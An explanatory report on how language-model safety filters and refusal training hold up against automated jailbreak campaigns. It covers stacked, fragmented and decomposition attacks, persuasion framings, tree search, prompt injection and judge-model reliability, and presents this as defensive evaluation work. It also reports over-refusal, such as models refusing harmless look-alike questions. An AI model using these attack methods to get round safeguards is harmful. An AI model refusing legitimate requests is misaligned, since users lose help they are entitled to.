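# How robust language-model safety filters are to automated and compositional attacks, and how defences are designed

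## Refusals, filters and the three kinds of compositional attack

A large language model is a program that learns from text to answer questions, write computer code and, increasingly, operate other software for a user. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their models as online services. They want to help almost everyone with almost everything, except for a small class of tasks, above all biological, chemical and cyber attacks. To withhold that help, they rely mainly on refusal training, which makes the model itself decline harmful requests, and on safety filters. A safety filter, or classifier, is a separate detector that reads prompts, answers or the model's internal activity and can block an exchange. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked.

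People used to write jailbreaks by hand, but software now writes many of them. Some attacks consist of parts that each look harmless on their own. Whether a defence can handle such an attack depends first on how much of it the defence receives as input.

### The path of a request

A modern language-model service runs several checks before it answers a request, and some checks continue afterwards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published ahead of the release of its GPT-6 Astra model, lists the layers as trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), about a model released in June 2026, uses the older security term "defense in depth" for the same idea, that no single mechanism is perfect but together they make misuse very difficult.

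An input filter checks the prompt before the model starts to reply, so it cannot take the reply into account. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, these checks cover stored memory, files, web search results and content from connected applications as well as the user's last message, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. The filter can stop the request, or the service can pass it to a weaker model.

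Whatever passes the filters reaches the model, which receives the whole conversation and the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt). After refusal training, it can decline a request or answer only the safe part. It has an advantage over a quick filter because it has to work out what a request means in order to answer it. But it is also the part of the system that the attacker addresses directly and can try to persuade. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, the company trains biology refusals separately from the filters so that the two do not share the same weaknesses. OpenAI also trained a stricter refusal boundary, which it switches on for accounts it considers higher risk.

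An output filter reads the answer as the model writes it, so the user may already have seen part of the answer by the time the filter cuts off the rest. To address this, OpenAI uses detectors that read the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes on the way to each word. The simplest such detectors are called probes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text while a separate check examines it, then either resumes the text or stops it for good. Some output filters read only the answer, while an exchange classifier also reads the prompt.

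Running a capable filter over all traffic takes a lot of compute, so developers often run a lighter one first. OpenAI's fast classifier checks only whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Anything it flags goes to a slower model, a "safety reasoner", which classifies the response by type of threat and blocks it if the risk is high.

What a user sees when a filter blocks a request varies by product. In Anthropic's apps, a request blocked on Fable 5 goes by default to one of the company's less capable Opus models, with a notice and a label naming the model that replied. If the user has turned this switching off, the conversation pauses instead. Anthropic also charges for some requests that its filters stop before any output, and says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. The charge is a nuisance for an ordinary user, but it adds up for a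 program that sends thousands of prompts.

A defence is stateless if it judges only the current request or exchange, as the filters described so far can, and stateful if it also uses earlier requests, as account-level monitoring does. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may send it to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer. The company can then add monitoring, apply stricter blocking, withdraw the biology or cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. Where another business builds a product on OpenAI's model, many people may share one account, and the business can attach an identifier to each person's traffic so that OpenAI can act against one of them without cutting off the rest. OpenAI describes account-level enforcement as "a coarse tool", since it will catch some people doing useful defensive work, and it runs trusted-access programmes with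 looser restrictions for researchers it has vetted. Account review is also slower than a filter, so the user may have had the answers for days before a decision is reached.

Adding layers helps to the extent that they fail on different inputs. Two filters that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their misses are independent, but still one in ten if they miss the same attacks. Attackers look for inputs that both filters miss.

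### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, defines a jailbreak as inducing a model to ignore or get around its safety behaviour and produce output it is meant to withhold. The entry covers attacks that alter the model's weights (its learned numbers) as well as attacks by prompt. In an attack on an online service, the attacker is a user who has no access to the weights and must work through the prompt.

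In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is usually the victim. For example, a person asks an assistant to summarise a web page that contains an instruction to forward the person's e-mail somewhere. People write "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking often enough that the software developer Simon Willison (2024) wrote a post to distinguish the two. OpenAI uses the term for both "direct" injection, in which a user tries to override the instructions of the system or the developer, and "indirect" injection, which comes through third-party content. Here, the term refers only to the indirect form.

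A filter against jailbreaks looks for dangerous content, so it may miss a prompt injection. The instruction injected into a web page may be ordinary (send a file, click a button) and wrong only because the user never asked for it. Banning the account would punish the user rather than the attacker.

### The red-teaming loop

Red teaming, a term from military exercises, means playing the adversary in order to find weaknesses before a real one does. Automated red teaming gives the job to software, usually another language model, and works as a loop:

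1. An attacker model receives a forbidden goal and writes a prompt.
2. The target, which may be a bare model or a model with its filters, answers or refuses.
3. A scorer decides whether the attack worked. This is often a judge model, a language model that decides whether an answer was harmful.
4. The score, and often the reply, goes back to the attacker model, which tries again.

Developers keep the prompts that worked as test cases, and often as training material for the next model. The loop can run thousands of times without a person reading anything, so the judge's errors go straight into the results. A judge may count a long, confident but useless answer as a success, or miss a harmful answer that the model has encoded.

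A static attack applies a fixed transformation to a request, regardless of the target's answers. An adaptive attack changes in response to what the target or its filter does. A multi-turn attack can still be static. For example, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which sets out a method for testing models against jailbreaks, includes follow-up messages with fixed wording that are sent whatever the model's first reply was.

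OpenAI tests Astra with both static and adaptive attacks. The static set consists of prompts that attacker models, including one named GPT-Red, wrote to break earlier OpenAI models. Such a set is easy to rerun and tests every model on the same prompts, but OpenAI acknowledges that this one puts the earlier models at a disadvantage because the attacks targeted them. To check whether Astra has learned something more general than the attacks it trained on, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker whose output it had kept out of Astra's training. In the adaptive tests, the attacker probes the model and changes strategy in response to its answers over several turns. With a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all *n*.

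OpenAI runs both of these tests on the model without its production filters, so they measure only refusal training. When it tested the full safeguards, much of its internal red teaming was done with access to the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and to the rules that the safeguards enforce. Outside testers were told at which stage the system had blocked them. An ordinary attacker gets far less feedback and should need longer to find the same weakness, but these tests don't show how much longer.

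### Attacks built from parts

A compositional attack is an attack built from parts, which may be techniques, pieces of text or whole requests. The kind of part determines where in the service the attack can be detected.

A stacked attack combines several jailbreak techniques in one prompt. *AI Security Leaderboard* calls the individual techniques primitives and treats a combination as the normal form of a jailbreak. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), which proposes a taxonomy for detecting jailbreaks, also describes attackers as often combining complementary techniques. One technique might give the model a persona, while another might re-encode the text into a form that safety training covered less well. Because the whole request is in one prompt, an input filter can in principle notice it, even when the filter cannot decode the content, since the odd form is a clue. The model may also refuse.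 If it doesn't, an output filter may still catch the answer, unless the attacker has had the answer disguised as well.

A fragmented prompt contains a harmful request in scattered pieces for the model to reassemble. It is like a child handing a parent a long shopping list and asking them to read out the first letter of every line. An input filter receives all the pieces but may not recognise the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), calls these reconstruction attacks. It notes that many become detectable only once the model begins to respond, because the model often reassembles the pieces in a way that resembles the ciphers that filters learn to block. Checking the answer therefore makes sense, but the attacker may also tell the model to disguise it, for instance by swapping sensitive terms for innocent ones, and an output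 filter may be unable to interpret the result without the prompt. An exchange classifier can check the answer against the prompt because it reads both.

A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into separate permissible requests whose answers the attacker combines. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) formalises the attack. The attacker has a strong model *S*, which refuses harmful requests, and a weak model *W*, which complies with them but lacks the ability to carry them out. The attacker turns the task *X* into harmless-looking sub-tasks *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, collects the answers *y*₁ to *y*ₙ from *S*, and has *W* assemble them into a final answer *Y*. *S* never receives *X*, so it gets no openly harmful request to refuse. The paper measures the attacker's gain, called misuse uplift, as the share of harmful tasks completed with the help of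 *S* minus the share that *W* completes alone.

On a strict reading none of this is a jailbreak, since the safeguards were right to allow each answer. Brown and colleagues give the example of people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and asked a model for cover letters and interview answers. An honest applicant could send the same words, so a filter that reads one exchange at a time cannot tell the two apart from the text, however accurate it is. Only a stateful defence could in principle detect the pattern, and it needs a stable identifier to link the requests, which attackers can undermine by rotating accounts. OpenAI already assumes in its threat model for Astra that a user may combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools, but steps sent to a competitor's service do not appear in OpenAI's records.

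### Success rates and false alarms

The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of confirmed successes divided by the number of attempts. Each study must define an attempt, because counting single prompts, whole conversations, or goals with a hundred tries allowed can produce very different rates. If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, an attack has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries.

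It must also define what counts as a success, because a success rate that combines minor jailbreaks with universal ones is a poor measure of danger. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It classes a jailbreak as minor if it unlocks only requests within this margin, and as narrow if it unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak is one technique that unlocks most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as biological weapons. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because a serious project takes many answers. OpenAI's working hypothesis for biology is that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over several steps, and with only a narrow jailbreak would have to redo much of the work of getting past the safeguards at each step.

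The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a defence blocks. An invented example shows why a success rate means nothing without it. Two filters face the same 100 attacks and the same 1,000 harmless questions:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed, out of 100 | 2 | 10 |
| Attack success rate | 2% | 10% |
| Harmless questions blocked, out of 1,000 | 400 | 5 |
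| False-positive rate | 40% | 0.5% |

Judged only by attack success rate, A is five times better. But it also rejects two in five harmless questions, so few people would keep using it. A filter that blocked every message would have an attack success rate of zero, which is better than either.

Filter A may not be the better detector. Many filters produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks, so a lower threshold on B might give the same figures as A. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the thresholds of two filter systems before comparing them, so that each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. Refusals on ordinary traffic are a slightly imperfect proxy for the false-positive rate, because a few of those conversations may deserve to be blocked. The same trade-off applies to refusal training.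 OpenAI cautions that some of the high robustness scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

Which requests count as "harmless" depends on what the developer intends the filter to cover. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a filter firing on content outside its intended scope. That scope includes dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, which can serve medicine or weapons. If a vaccine researcher's virology question goes to a weaker model, she can't use Fable 5 for that work, but the filter made no error by this definition.

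## Large automated attack campaigns: what they count and what they show

In June 2026 the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), a research institute in Turin, published the results of an automated campaign against two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. In September Nicola Franco, who heads its AI Security Lab, added Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, and had a new panel of judge models reassess every apparent success. The revised paper, Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), includes enough of the underlying counts to check its conclusions, most of which hold, though a few need correcting.

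### How AI4I ran the campaign

The campaign used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and 55 subcategories, ranging from malware, fraud and child exploitation to copyright infringement and medical advice. None of the subcategories explicitly covers biological or chemical weapons, so the results are only loosely relevant to the misuse that developers worry about most.

An attacker model wrote the hostile prompts. It was an uncensored open-weight model, which anyone can download and which does not refuse, and it could read only the text that the target returned. It used four kinds of attack:

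- Static transformations followed six fixed rules, which re-encoded the text, enciphered it, split it into pieces, put sample exchanges in front of it, or wrapped it in a stock role-play or an encyclopedia-style article. The splitting rule produces a simple fragmented prompt.
- In one-shot persuasion, the attacker model recasts the request once, for instance with an appeal to authority or a hypothetical, and gets no second try.
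- In iterative refinement, the attacker model reads the target's refusal and rewrites the prompt, up to 12 times in each of eight parallel streams, and stops at the first success.
- In tree search, the attacker model writes several variants, drops the ones that drew the least promising replies and extends the others, for up to three rounds.

Only iterative refinement and tree search adapt to the target's answers. Persuasion does not, but it isn't a fixed transformation either, because the attacker model writes a new framing for each request.

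During the attacks, a scorer model rated the replies, and Franco treated those it flagged only as candidate jailbreaks. Five judge models from five companies then assessed every flagged reply. Franco counted a jailbreak as confirmed if at least four of the five rated the reply genuinely harmful.

Each prompt produced by a static transformation counts as one "attempt", and so does each whole tree search, however many prompts it uses. The attempts in the results total about 149,000 across the three models. The "hundreds of thousands" in the abstract is presumably the number of individual prompts.

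The judges rated one reply at a time, against one harmful request, so the campaign is no evidence about decomposition attacks.

### The rates

The table gives the confirmed success rates in the June version and the September revision. The bottom row pools the two attacks that AI4I ran in full against all three models, so only that row allows a direct comparison of totals across the models. Its June values are calculated from the published counts.

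| Attack | Opus 4.8, June | Opus 4.8, September | Fable 5, June | Fable 5, September | Fable 5.1, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static transformations | 0.18% | 0.17% | 0.04% | 0.04% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.67% | 3.00% | 0.54% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative refinement (partial) | 7.98% | 7.66% | 4.30% | 4.70% | not run |
| Tree search | 11.51% | 8.52% | 6.10% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
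| Persuasion and tree search pooled | 7.59% | 5.76% | 3.32% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Static transformations almost never worked. The judges confirmed 80 successes in 46,956 attempts (0.17%) on Opus 4.8, and 17 in the same number of attempts on Fable 5. Comparing 0.17% with the 8.52% for tree search exaggerates the gap, because each request had six static attempts but only one tree search. Even if all 80 successes fell on different requests, the six rules together unlocked only 1.0% of the requests, against 8.5% for tree search.

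Franco concludes that adaptive attacks account for most of the remaining weakness, and that the weakness is "contextual, not lexical", meaning that the attacks that still work change the apparent purpose of a request and leave its wording readable. The evidence supports the claim about context better than the claim about adaptation. Persuasion is not adaptive, yet it produced 597 of the 1,282 confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5.1. Roughly half of the tree-search successes against the two Fable models came at the first step, according to counts that differ slightly from the final ones, and further rounds added fewer and fewer. Stock role-play and the encyclopedia article also change the apparent purpose of a request, but they failed, as did the ciphers. The framings that worked were written for the particular request, such as a compliance team modelling fraud or a researcher studying coercion.

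The three models fail on different kinds of requests. On the two matched attacks, 9.24% of cybersecurity attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with 0.28% against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1. The worst subcategory for Opus 4.8 was phishing and ransomware, at 26.7%. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation (45.6%) and white-collar crime (31.7%). Fable 5 had the lowest attack success rate of the three in nine of the ten categories but the highest on misinformation, at 21.7%.

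Some of these figures changed substantially without any change in the models. In June, the attack success rate for phishing and ransomware on Opus 4.8 was about 11.5%. It more than doubled in September, under a stricter voting rule. The June figure was lower because it pooled all the attacks, including the tens of thousands of static attempts that almost never work, and adding failed attempts lowers a campaign's overall rate.

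These rates describe determined attacks that use harmful requests. Most interactions with a public service are neither hostile nor about anything harmful, so the rates can't be multiplied by the volume of traffic. They therefore don't support Franco's warning that, with millions of interactions a day, rates of this size mean a steady stream of harmful output.

### Refusing often and resisting well

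Under tree search, Fable 5 often returned an empty reply, which the judges cannot rate as harmful. This may partly explain why its attack success rate was lower than Opus 4.8's, at 5.02% against 8.52%. Opus 4.8 answered 91.0% of the matched attempts, Fable 5.1 76.4% and Fable 5 56.1%.

The success rate is therefore the product of two quantities:

success rate = share of attempts answered × success rate among answered attempts

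For Fable 5 under tree search, this comes to 51.5% × 9.74% = 5.02%. For Opus 4.8 it is 84.1% × 10.13% = 8.52%. Franco gives the success rates among answered attempts for each attack, and the shares answered follow by division:

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Share answered | 84% | 52% | 72% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
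| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Share answered | 98% | 61% | 80% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

After this correction, tree search succeeds about as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8, so nearly all of Fable 5's lead against tree search came from answering less. The correction changes little for persuasion attacks, whose success rates against the two models remain far apart.

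Whether answering fewer prompts protects a model depends on which prompts go unanswered. Suppose a model returned nothing to half of all hostile prompts, chosen at random, and gave harmful help in one of ten replies to the rest. An attacker who sent each blocked prompt again would soon get an answer, with the same one-in-ten chance of harmful help as from a model that answers everything. If a second model returned nothing to every prompt about ransomware, however it was worded, sending those prompts again would not help the attacker. Both models could have the same overall rate in a campaign like this one.

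The corrected rates also have a selection problem. Franco describes the persuasion result as a difference "among prompts they all answered", but his table uses a different set for each model, made up of the prompts that model answered. If the most blatant prompts to Fable 5 drew empty replies, the ones it answered were better disguised, and its 9.74% rate makes it look weaker than it would on the prompts that Opus 4.8 answered. The uncorrected rate is the relevant one for an operator who wants to know how often an attack produces harmful text, while the corrected rate is more useful for judging how the model behaves once a prompt reaches it.

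### Did the model refuse, or did a filter block it?

Anthropic's documentation suggests that a safety classifier caused many of the empty replies, which Franco reads as the model declining to engage. A model that declines because of its refusal training normally writes at least a sentence. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a safety classifier stops a request before any output, the response has empty content, a stop reason of "refusal" and, in most cases, a policy category such as "cyber". The page lists Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 among the models with such classifiers, but not Opus 4.8.

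The pattern of successes fits this explanation. Anthropic runs classifiers on every user request to the two Fable models, and offensive cybersecurity techniques are among their targets. Attacks in that area almost never succeeded against either Fable model, while Opus 4.8 did badly. If the empty replies are mostly filter blocks, the campaign compared one model without filters to two models with them. Franco's caveat that the study does not model production safeguards would then be only partly right, since at least one production filter was probably running.

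The evidence isn't conclusive. Opus 4.8 also returned nothing to 9% of attempts, so empty replies must have another cause as well. AI4I reached all three models through a hosted gateway (an intermediary service), and a fault there could also produce an empty reply. Franco does not break down the empty replies by cause, so readers cannot tell a model's refusal from a filter's block.

Testers could remove most of the doubt by logging the stop reason and the category with every reply. They should also log which model replied, because if the service has passed a blocked Fable 5 request to Opus 4.8, a harmful answer from Opus would wrongly count against Fable. They should log the date too, because Anthropic has changed Fable 5's filter since recalling the model in June.

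### How far to trust the judges

The June panel had three judges and required two votes to confirm a reply. One judge confirmed 99–100% of the replies it received, so in practice a flagged reply needed only one vote from the other two. When the panel had five judges and required four votes, the confirmed total fell from 1,620 to 1,315 for Opus 4.8 and from 702 to 620 for Fable 5. AI4I's *Jailbreaks and Frontier Models* (2026), the institute's announcement of the study, includes only the June totals.

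The one rate that rose was for iterative refinement against Fable 5, where confirmed jailbreaks went from 162 to 177 out of the same 3,766 attempts. The new panel is stricter overall about what counts as a jailbreak, but it also judges some replies harmful that the old panel did not.

The five judges still differ a great deal. Of 6,840 flagged replies, GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5%, Qwen3.8 Max, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each confirmed between 58% and 66%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0%. Apart from Gemini, the judges agree with one another on 81–89% of replies. Because Gemini confirms so few replies, the four-vote rule nearly requires the other four to be unanimous.

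Franco kept every judge's vote, so he could recompute the attack success rates at each threshold. Fable 5 has the lowest rate at every threshold, but the order of the other two models varies. When four votes are required, attacks succeed on 8.19% of matched attempts against Fable 5.1 and 5.76% against Opus 4.8. With three, the rates are 9.35% and 8.68%, and with one or two, Opus 4.8 has the higher rate. The judges disagree more about replies from Opus 4.8, so the threshold affects its rate more.

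The panel's results also show that a single scorer can greatly overstate an attack's success. In the iterative-refinement attack on Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the replies that the scorer had flagged. The scorer alone would have given a success rate of about 49%, compared with the panel's 7.66%. But the panel never receives the replies that the scorer missed, so it can correct false positives but not false negatives, and the true rates may be higher.

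No one has audited these verdicts by hand at scale, although AI4I did audit a sample from the static campaigns. Franco read a random selection of persuasion replies from Fable 5.1 that all five judges had rated harmful. About a fifth opened like refusals but then gave the requested content. One reply called the request emotional abuse and went on to list manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". Franco counts such replies as jailbreaks. That is easy to accept for another reply in the sample, which set out a seven-step deception, but harder for the list of tactics, since a guide for victims might contain the same list. Fable 5.1's 45.6% is for the psychological manipulation subcategory, so the verdicts on borderline replies like this one could change that figure considerably.

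Even a unanimous panel may be wrong about whether an answer would work. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, collected 154 replies that models had written to look harmful while containing deliberate errors. Five existing evaluation methods each labelled 57% to 96% of them as successful jailbreaks. The researchers then built a checker that splits a reply into steps, looks up each step on the web, tests whether their order is workable and scores the whole reply. The checker still accepted 42% of the flawed replies.

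The checker rejected 51.0%, 34.7% and 22.1% of sampled successes from three public benchmarks and none from a fourth. These figures measure disagreement with the original labels, and no independent expert determined which was right. The checker can also pass instructions too vague to follow. It is suitable for assessing replies about exploit code or drug synthesis, but not for cases where any compliance is a failure, such as sexual material about children. Wu and colleagues put the cost at about $200 per 1,000 replies, so checking all 6,840 of AI4I's flagged replies would cost roughly $1,400.

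*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ability Anthropic's models lose when jailbroken, using 28 jailbreaks and five benchmarks. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost only 7.7%. These results concern what a jailbroken model can do, so they don't show that any particular reply confirmed by AI4I's judges is useful. But they make it unsafe to assume that most successes against leading models are useless, especially as models improve.

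### Is Fable 5.1 really weaker than Fable 5?

On the matched attacks, the success rate tripled from 2.72% against Fable 5 to 8.19% against Fable 5.1. Persuasion succeeded 33 times against the older model and 597 times against the newer one, which accounts for two thirds of the extra successes. However, AI4I changed the attacker between the two rounds because the first was no longer the strongest available. It used a version of Qwen3-32B against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a version of the later Qwen3.8-27B against Fable 5.1. A stronger attacker would have raised the rate even if Anthropic had changed nothing.

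Franco gives three reasons to think that the new attacker explains only part of the gap. One is that a stronger attacker should help about equally in every kind of attack, but he finds a large gap under persuasion and a gap of "exactly zero" under tree search once he excludes unanswered attempts. His own table contradicts the zero, with rates of 9.74% for Fable 5 and 12.07% for Fable 5.1, a difference of more than three standard errors if the attempts are independent. The paper's conclusion also still gives the June figure for Opus 4.8, which is 89% resistance to its worst attack. The study's tables are therefore a more reliable source for its numbers than its text.

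The correction weakens the argument but does not refute it, because the newer model's rate is still about 14 times the older one's under persuasion and only 1.2 times under tree search. But the argument's premise is doubtful. A better writer should help most with one-shot persuasion, where the gap is largest, because that attack depends on a single prompt, while a tree search gives even a mediocre writer many chances.

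Franco's second reason is that success on child-safety requests under tree search fell from 10.17% to 5.49%, and a stronger attacker should not make a target look safer. The drop is good evidence that the model or its filter improved in that category, but it doesn't rule out a large effect from the attacker in other categories. He also notes that the two attackers are similar in size and lineage, but this is weak evidence that they are similarly strong, because one is a later generation.

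A change of scorer also complicates the tree-search results. In the first round, a separate model scored the replies during the search, while in the Fable 5.1 round the attacker model scored them itself. The panel confirmed 93.8% of the replies the attacker model flagged, compared with 59.9% of those flagged for Fable 5. The higher confirmation rate may mean that the attacker model flagged only the obvious cases, in which case the tree-search rate for Fable 5.1 is too low.

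Coverage was also uneven. A bug stopped iterative refinement against Fable 5 after 27 of the 55 subcategories. The same attack covered 38 on Opus 4.8, and AI4I abandoned it against Fable 5.1 because of the cost. Franco defends only the direction of the persuasion result, not its size, which seems right. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but AI4I has not done so.

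### Other campaigns, other counts

AI4I's campaign found 620 confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5, while a large campaign by the non-profit FAR.AI found no universal ones. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the campaign ran several hundred thousand prompts, built as stacked attacks, against four models. It counted only universal jailbreaks, defined as those that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It also found none for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one for either model this way would cost an attacker over $14,000.

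The two results are compatible because a model can be vulnerable to many tailored prompts without being vulnerable to one reusable method. AI4I counted every request that the attacker got the model to answer using a prompt tailored to that request, in categories that include insults and misinformation. FAR.AI looked for a single reusable method in a few of the most dangerous domains.

FAR.AI's other two targets, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did much worse. Each was jailbroken for under $300, in some cases with components from public forums and code repositories. Franco tested six static transformations on two models from one company, and they failed. He takes this as strong evidence that obfuscation alone no longer works against frontier models, but the test is too narrow to support that claim.

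Success rates vary just as widely in adaptive campaigns. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), an automated attack over several turns succeeded 96–100% of the time against six models and 42–78% against four others. Turning on extended reasoning, in which a model works through a request before it answers, cut the attack's success rate against one model from 97% to 42%. These figures are not comparable with AI4I's 5–9% because the targets, the attack and the judging all differ.

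### An expert-written set for comparison

Human experts can supply the harmless requests and the check on the judges that AI4I's campaign lacks. For *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), professional red teamers at the data company Scale AI wrote 500 adversarial prompts about weapons of mass destruction, political violence and crime. Each has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic. In one pair about a famous 1950 robbery in Boston, the harmful prompt is a request for methods that would work today, and the harmless one is only a question about what happened.

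The writers also composed four to seven yes-or-no questions for each prompt, for example whether a reply names specific ingredients for an explosive. Three judge models answer the questions by majority vote, and the share of "yes" answers, averaged over all prompts, is the tested model's risk score. This score differs from an attack success rate because a reply can receive a partial score. Human labellers agreed with 92% of the majority vote's "yes" answers (its precision), and the vote found 94% of the labellers' "yes" answers (its recall). Judges probably agree more easily on narrow questions than on whether a reply is "genuinely harmful". No such comparison with human labels exists for AI4I's verdicts.

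The harmless twins make over-refusal visible. Knight and colleagues tested 26 models, now outdated:

| Model | Average risk score (0–100) | Harmless twins refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8% |
| o1 | 21.7 | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, but it refused more than one in five harmless questions. The o1 model had a somewhat higher risk score and refused about a quarter as many. We cannot tell from AI4I's campaign whether Fable 5's empty replies come with a similar rate of refusals on harmless questions.

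In FORTRESS, too, prompts that relied on psychological and social manipulation were the most effective, and those that relied on style and wording were the least effective. People wrote the FORTRESS prompts in spring 2025 for older models from several companies, so the agreement with AI4I is some evidence that framing is a general weakness.

FORTRESS has limits that an automated campaign does not. Its prompts are single messages that don't adapt to the target's responses, and only 30 of them concern biology. The writers were experts in red teaming but lacked the specialist knowledge of a real weapons maker. They also developed the prompts by probing particular models, which may disadvantage similar models. A public prompt set quickly becomes less useful as a test because developers can train on it, whereas an attacker model writes new prompts for each target.

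### Using the results in defence

The case for retesting every release holds whatever the exact size of the Fable 5.1 result. Child-safety attacks using tree search succeeded about half as often against the new model, while Franco found persuasion far more effective. An average would have obscured both changes. Knight and colleagues found similar reversals in earlier generations, with higher risk scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet than for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-4o on most topics. A developer that reuses the previous version's assessment, or looks only at the total, can miss a serious regression in one category.

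Static attacks remain useful as regression tests, though passing them shows only that old faults have not come back. Because the expected success rate is close to zero, even a few dozen new successes would stand out. FAR.AI's easy successes against two current models are a reason to keep running these tests.

New defensive work should focus on framing attacks, which have higher success rates. A filter designed to detect strange encodings will miss a request that reads like an ordinary message from a compliance officer. Franco recommends monitoring that takes context into account. An exchange classifier has an advantage because it can assess what the answer would enable, regardless of the user's stated purpose. But real compliance officers, novelists and researchers use the same frames, so developers need to test new filters on harmless versions of each framed attack to measure how many legitimate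 requests they would block.

Developers can also train a model on the attacks and their twins, but one that learns to refuse one attacker's frames may still comply with another's.

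## Training experiments: do generated attacks make models more robust?

An attack that gets past one model can help to train the next. Adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks made against it, works as a loop:

1. People or software generate attacks.
2. The developer labels the right behaviour for each attack, either by writing out the reply the model should give or by setting up a score for its replies.
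3. The developer retrains the model on the attacks, mixed with ordinary training data.
4. The attacker starts again on the new model, and whatever still works goes into the next round.

Developers can train a model on generated attacks by supplying written replies for it to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), or by scoring the model's own replies so that training makes the high-scoring kind more likely (reinforcement learning). They also train filters on generated attacks.

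The training data must include harmless prompts that look like attacks. If every role-play in the data ends in a refusal, a model can do perfectly in training by refusing all role-play, and it will then refuse a novelist's harmless requests too. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case. A training method called LLM-LAT almost eliminated harmful replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, but the share of harmless, dangerous-sounding questions that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

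### Training on combined tactics

The main training evidence on stacked attacks dates from 2024. For *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for jailbreaks that users had tried without being asked to. The researchers read about 200 of the prompts and listed 35 tactics, then had GPT-4 search almost 17,000 prompts for those tactics and for new ones. This produced about 105,000 instances of tactics, which they grouped into about 5,700 clusters. The tactics included putting a content warning before the request and presenting the harm as a joke.

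A language model then rewrote plain harmful requests, using two to seven randomly chosen tactics for each, which makes the results stacked attacks. Two classifiers removed rewrites that had drifted off the topic or were no longer dangerous. The finished dataset, WildJailbreak, has about 262,000 pairs of prompts and replies:

- about 50,000 plain harmful requests, with refusals
- about 50,000 plain harmless questions that resemble them, with helpful answers
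- about 83,000 stacked attacks, with refusals
- about 79,000 harmless prompts written in the style of stacked attacks, with helpful answers

The researchers trained several versions of Llama 2 7B, each on 300,000 general examples plus a different part of WildJailbreak. They tested the models on 2,000 new stacked attacks, 250 new harmless look-alikes, plain harmful requests from a public benchmark, and a public set of human-written "Do Anything Now" (DAN) jailbreak templates.

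| Added to the general data | Stacked attacks that succeed | Look-alikes refused | Plain harmful requests that succeed | DAN jailbreaks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.0% | 0.8% | 59.1% | 66.0% |
| All four kinds of prompt | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 14.0% |
| Plain prompts only, harmful and harmless | 57.5% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 43.7% |
| Stacked attacks and their look-alikes only | 2.5% | 2.8% | 20.8% | 16.0% |
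| Harmful prompts only, plain and stacked | 0.2% | 54.4% | 5.7% | 36.7% |

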